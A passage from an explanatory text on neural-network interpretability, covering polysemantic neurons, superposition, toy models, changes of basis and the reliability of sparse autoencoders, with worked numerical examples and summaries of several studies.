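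Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Many neurons therefore help to recall each fact, and some, like the one for "John", help to recall several. The code for facts is therefore distributed by Hinton and colleagues' definition, even if each neuron represents only one concept.

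## Superposition and the choice of features

The neuron behind "John" responded to two questions that seemed unrelated, but it had the same effect on the model's output both times. Other neurons are harder to explain this way. In ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several meanings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes both examples from a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues.

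The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". If a layer of 1,000 units represents 5,000 features, and each feature changes the activity of at least one unit, then units respond to at least five features on average. Superposition therefore guarantees that some units are polysemantic, but units can also be polysemantic without it.

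### One unit or a whole layer

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, pointed out that polysemanticity and superposition need different evidence. A researcher can show that a unit is polysemantic by studying that unit alone. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, so showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has units.

One example comes from the Pythia language models, which receive "social security" as two separate tokens. Three neurons in one layer responded to the phrase but mostly not to either word alone. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Yet the three neurons' summed activity distinguished "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words in the data. The code for this phrase is clearly distributed over several polysemantic neurons, but this result doesn't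 establish how many features the model represents.

To support the claim that features outnumber neurons, Gurnee and colleagues argued that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably represents more people than that. The estimate is plausible, but the argument assumes a separate feature for each person. They mention elsewhere that a model could represent a living female soccer player by combining neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". If a model represents people through such combinations, it could represent millions of them with far fewer features. Whether features outnumber neurons therefore depends partly on what researchers count as a feature.

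A layer can also be in superposition without spreading any feature over several units. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that together represent 200 features, with each neuron representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Later layers can use information about the type of text to determine which of a neuron's two features is present. A localist could say that each neuron is dedicated to one feature within each context, as with place cells in different rooms.

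### Three colours in two units

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to calculate by hand. Two units represent three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Each row of the table shows the two units' activity when one feature is present at full strength and the other two are absent. On a graph with one unit's activity on each axis, the rows are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart.

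| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 0 |
| **Green** | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| **Blue** | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features, and unit 2 responds to green and blue in opposite directions. To read red back, a later stage multiplies each unit's activity by the number in the red row and adds the products. If the true amounts are *r*, *g* and *b*, the result is

*r* − *g*/2 − *b*/2,

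and the readouts for green and blue follow the same pattern. The subtracted halves are interference, the effect of the other features on the readout for red.

When only red is present, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the later stage sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU that many artificial units use, it recovers the colour exactly. When red and green are both at full strength, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it recovers the right colours at half their strength. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the green readout is −0.1, which is set to zero, and green is lost. A better readout could still recover it, because no other mixture of at most two colours produces the same activity. But the blending that made Ann and Bob together look like Carol also occurs when all three colours are equally strong. Both units are then at zero, just as when nothing is present, so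 no readout can tell white from black.

Sharing units is worthwhile when features seldom occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, one unit and two features, each present with probability *p* independently of the other. If the unit is dedicated to the first feature and the readout always treats the second as absent, the expected squared error is *p*. If instead the first feature sets the unit to +1 and the second sets it to −1, the readout can use the sign to tell them apart. It fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability *p*². It then misses both, so the expected error is 2*p*². For features that are present 1 percent of the time, the dedicated unit gives an error of 0.01 and the shared unit 0.0002. The dedicated unit does better only if each feature is present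 more than half the time.

### Toy networks and a theory

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that ordinary training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to reproduce a list of artificial features after passing it through a layer with fewer units than features.

With two units and five features of unequal importance, the network stored more features when they were present less often. When all five were always present, it gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and did not store the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions, like the +1 and −1 above. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without ReLU at the output never stored more features than they had units.

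These experiments established that superposition happens in trained networks, at least small ones. They can't show how common it is elsewhere, because Elhage and colleagues supplied the features and used more features than units. The team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

They also had trouble defining a feature. Their preferred working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The definition also brings the superposition hypothesis surprisingly close to localism, because on this view a real network is a compressed imitation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

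Ivanitskiy and colleagues developed a theory of how many features can be present at once before the readout fails. They treated each feature as either present or absent and asked only whether the readout identifies the right ones. If features are present at random and their directions are well spread out, the readout from a layer of *d* units with *n* possible features almost always succeeds with up to about *d*/log *n* features present. If it must succeed for every possible combination, the limit falls to about √*d*, even with the best-spread directions they studied. With 10,000 units and a million features, these limits are about 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

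Interference in large layers can be much milder than in the example with colours. When *n* arrows of length 1 share *d* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√[(*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))].

For three features in two units this gives 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. For 20,000 features in 1,000 units the minimum is only 0.03. Under this theory, superposition is therefore a sensible strategy for a large network whose features are rare. The theory takes the features as given, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular polysemantic unit results from this strategy.

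### Sharing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes how units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. Training starts from random connections, so one unit may happen to begin as the best match for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both connections, even though other units are free. This can happen when a penalty on activity, or noise in the units, leads the network to concentrate each feature in one unit.

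A rough calculation shows how often two features should share a unit. Suppose there are 256 features and 4,096 units, and each feature's best-matching unit is random. There are 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing a unit, so about eight pairs will. If two features push their unit in the same direction, they interfere, and training tends to move one of them to another unit. If they push in opposite directions, a readout can tell them apart by sign, so training does little to separate them. About half of the eight pairs would therefore remain. With only 256 units, still enough for one per feature, about 64 pairs would remain.

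This assumes that the two features rarely occur together. If they often did, they would cancel each other out, and training would tend to separate them. The accidental account is also compatible with superposition, since a network could have some units of each kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions another possible cause, which is that training with noise such as dropout leads a network to spread each feature redundantly over several units.

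Units can also be polysemantic because the features don't line up with the units' axes. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. The table compares this explanation with the other two.

| Why a unit responds to two unrelated features | Directions of the features | If units outnumber features |
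|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Too many to be at right angles | The need to share disappears |
| Accident | Overlapping, although there is room to separate them | Some sharing remains, depending on the starting connections |
| Tilted axes | At right angles | Sharing remains, but rotating the axes removes it |

The clearest test would use a network whose features the researchers chose. They could give it more units than features and compare random starting connections with ones that match each feature to its own unit. If only the random start produced polysemantic units, those units would be accidents of that start. If the researchers then added features until there were more features than units, and the network could still recover them all, the matched start would no longer prevent features from sharing units, and the cause would be superposition.

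The test is harder in a language model because a wider model may also learn more features. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model might replace a single feature for text in capitals with separate ones for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code. Either account could therefore explain polysemantic units that persisted as the model grew.

Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a readout can still recover them, even when units are plentiful. Two features that share a unit by accident can meet this definition, so they also measure the number of recoverable features per unit. Only a value above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than it has units.

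### Changing the axes

The tilted axes raise a problem for localism itself. Suppose two units, with activities *a* and *b*, represent Ann by the pattern (1, 1) and Bob by (1, −1). Both units respond to both people, so the code is distributed. But we can also describe the same activity with two other numbers, *u* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/2. Ann becomes (1, 0) and Bob becomes (0, 1), so each person has their own coordinate, as in a localist code. We have changed only the description of the network, by rotating the axes of the graph by 45 degrees and rescaling them.

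The same can be done for any set of linearly independent patterns, where none is a weighted sum of the others. Each pattern then has a set of weights that gives 1 for that pattern and 0 for the rest. The axes sometimes have to be skewed as well as rotated. For the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, *a* − *b* picks out the first and *b* picks out the second. If 500 people each have a random pattern of activity over 1,000 units, the patterns will almost certainly be independent, so some set of axes gives each person a dedicated unit. A localist who claims only that such axes exist is therefore claiming almost nothing about the network.

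The redescription fails when patterns are not independent. In the earlier three-unit code, Carol's pattern was the sum of Ann's and Bob's, so any quantity that is zero for Ann and Bob is also zero for Carol. It also fails for the three colours, because two units allow only two independent patterns. Codes in superposition are therefore the ones that no choice of axes can make localist, if there are only as many axes as units.

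Localism is a substantive claim only if researchers have grounds other than the responses for choosing the axes. Choosing axes because they make the responses tidy is like grouping people to suit the responses, which made a textbook distributed code localist for seven out of eight people. Researchers need a reason to prefer *a* and *b* to *u* and *v* before they look at the responses.

One reason is that some operations act on each unit separately. If ReLU acts on *a* and *b*, Bob's pattern (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If it acted on *u* and *v* instead, Bob's (0, 1) would stay the same. A network that applies ReLU to *a* and *b* therefore treats those axes differently from others. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. They say the running total that later layers of a language model read has no such axes. Engineers could transform that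 total in any reversible way, undo the transformation in the connections that read it, and get a model that behaves identically, so it makes little sense to ask whether single positions in the total are localist.

Brains arguably have privileged axes too. A neuron fires when its own input passes a threshold, and it sends the same spikes to all its targets, but there may be nothing in the brain that corresponds to *u*. A later neuron could compute *u* by adding its two inputs, but that neuron would itself be a unit, and a localist could say that it codes for Ann.

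Privileged axes make a network's features more likely to line up with its neurons, but don't guarantee it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the 50 neurons that best detected a phrase like "social security" did better than the best 50 of many random axes through the same activity. This is good evidence that the neuron axes matter in those layers, even though the neurons were polysemantic.

### A localist description in new axes

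If the neurons are polysemantic, researchers can look for other axes in which each feature has its own unit. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on a layer's activity. It has many more units than the layer, often 32 times as many. Researchers call the autoencoder's units latents to distinguish them from the layer's own.

The autoencoder works in two steps. An encoder calculates the activity of each latent, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, from the layer's activity **x**, and sets most of them to zero. A decoder then rebuilds **x** as a weighted sum

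**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …,

where **d**₁ is the direction belonging to the first latent. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *z* values. Other versions simply keep the largest *k* values and discard the rest. Without some such limit, there would be endless ways to write the same activity, since there are more directions than dimensions.

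For the two colour units, an ideal autoencoder would learn three latents, one each for red, green and blue, with directions 120 degrees apart. It would thus give a localist description of the network's distributed code. Rotating the two original axes couldn't do this, because each colour needs its own axis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the method can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them doesn't show that superposition was there.

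The latents are also part of the researchers' model, not of the network, whose later layers still take the activity of the original units as input. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is evidence about the network only if the network itself uses that latent's direction.

One reason for doubt is that the latents depend on how many the researchers ask for. In a larger dictionary (the set of directions), one latent may split into several narrower ones, such as separate latents for different kinds of capital letters. Both descriptions may be accurate at different levels of detail. But then the researchers partly choose the number of features, and they face the same difficulty that the localist has with kinds of toast.

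The preference for sparse descriptions can also distort features. Suppose a network represents "bird" and "robin" in separate directions, and both are present whenever a text mentions a robin. An accurate description of each robin needs two active latents, but the autoencoder can use just one if the robin latent's direction combines robin and bird. The reconstruction is just as good, but the bird latent now fires for every bird except robins. Chanin and colleagues studied this effect in 2025 and called it absorption, because one latent absorbs part of what another represents. Someone who looked only at the bird latent's strongest responses would not notice that robins were missing.

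A related problem, hedging, occurs when one latent mixes two features that often appear together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces both splitting and hedging to this co-occurrence, and concludes that both can occur even in small dictionaries. Choosing a smaller dictionary therefore won't necessarily prevent splitting.

The latents can also differ between autoencoders trained on the same activity from different random starts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that individual features are unstable across such runs, but the subspaces they lie in (planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) are reproducible. We would expect this from the change-of-axes argument where nothing fixes the axes. For example, two autoencoders could find the same plane containing Ann's and Bob's patterns but use different axes within it.

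### Controls with random directions and random networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial activity whose true features they knew. They combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variation in that version's activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 43 percent. It recovered 99.9 percent in the other version, where all features were equally common.

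The failures are less complete than the 7 to 9 percent recovery rate suggests, because the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all occurrences. Recovering these may be enough to describe roughly what a network usually does, but it is a poor result for anyone looking for a grandmother unit, since most familiar people and things come up rarely.

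There is no list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with ones whose decoders they restricted during training. In one kind, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The second kind scored nearly the same as the normal autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a short description predicted a latent's activity, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing single facts in the model.

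The near-random directions were less constrained than they seem. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. These autoencoders could therefore learn a good deal about the model's features. Autoencoders with fully fixed directions are a fairer test of chance, and they did worse. One explained 58 percent of the variation, compared with 85 percent for the normal version, and others scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal versions.

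On one test, though, even fixed random directions matched trained ones. When the researchers picked the single latent that best detected a concept, such as the language of a text, random and trained directions both scored 0.70 in one comparison. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, just as every person in the random code was the one that some unit responded to most strongly. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

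In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They gave Pythia models random connections, trained normal autoencoders on the models' activity, and had another model describe the latents. In the larger models, the descriptions predicted the latents' activity about as well as they did for trained models. When the researchers gave each word a new random pattern every time it appeared, the descriptions' accuracy fell to about chance.

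This is probably because a random network still receives words, and the same word produces a similar pattern each time. An autoencoder can then find an easily described latent for "Tuesday", although the network has learned nothing. Consistent with this, the latents from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we'd expect of more abstract features. A good description of a latent therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature, but the range of words that activate it provides some evidence.

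Other comparisons in 2026 favoured trained autoencoders on reconstruction. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), autoencoders with random directions needed at least several hundred active latents per token, and still reconstructed the activity less well than trained ones that used fewer. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) had more mixed results for a network trained on disease histories. Its autoencoder left only 0.2 percent of the variation unexplained, against 67 percent for random directions. The network's own units, counted only when strongly active, were easier to describe than the autoencoder's latents, since explicit rules predicted their activity with a score of 0.75, against 0.70 for the latents. But these units left 81 percent of the variation unexplained. If most neurons in language models also have one main job, as Cammarata estimates, researchers may need new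 axes there less than they assumed.

None of these scores directly tests whether a network uses a latent's direction as a unit. Shi and colleagues separate four claims that researchers tend to treat as one: a readout can recover a feature, an autoencoder has found its true direction, the reconstruction can replace the original activity, and changing the feature alters behaviour in the way the explanation predicts. Only the last claim is close to what localists mean by "codes for". For the bird latent, researchers could predict how strengthening its direction should change what the model writes about robins and other birds. If autoencoders from different random starts found the same direction, and strengthening it changed the model's output as predicted while strengthening the best of many random directions did not, researchers would have good reason to treat it as a unit of the network.
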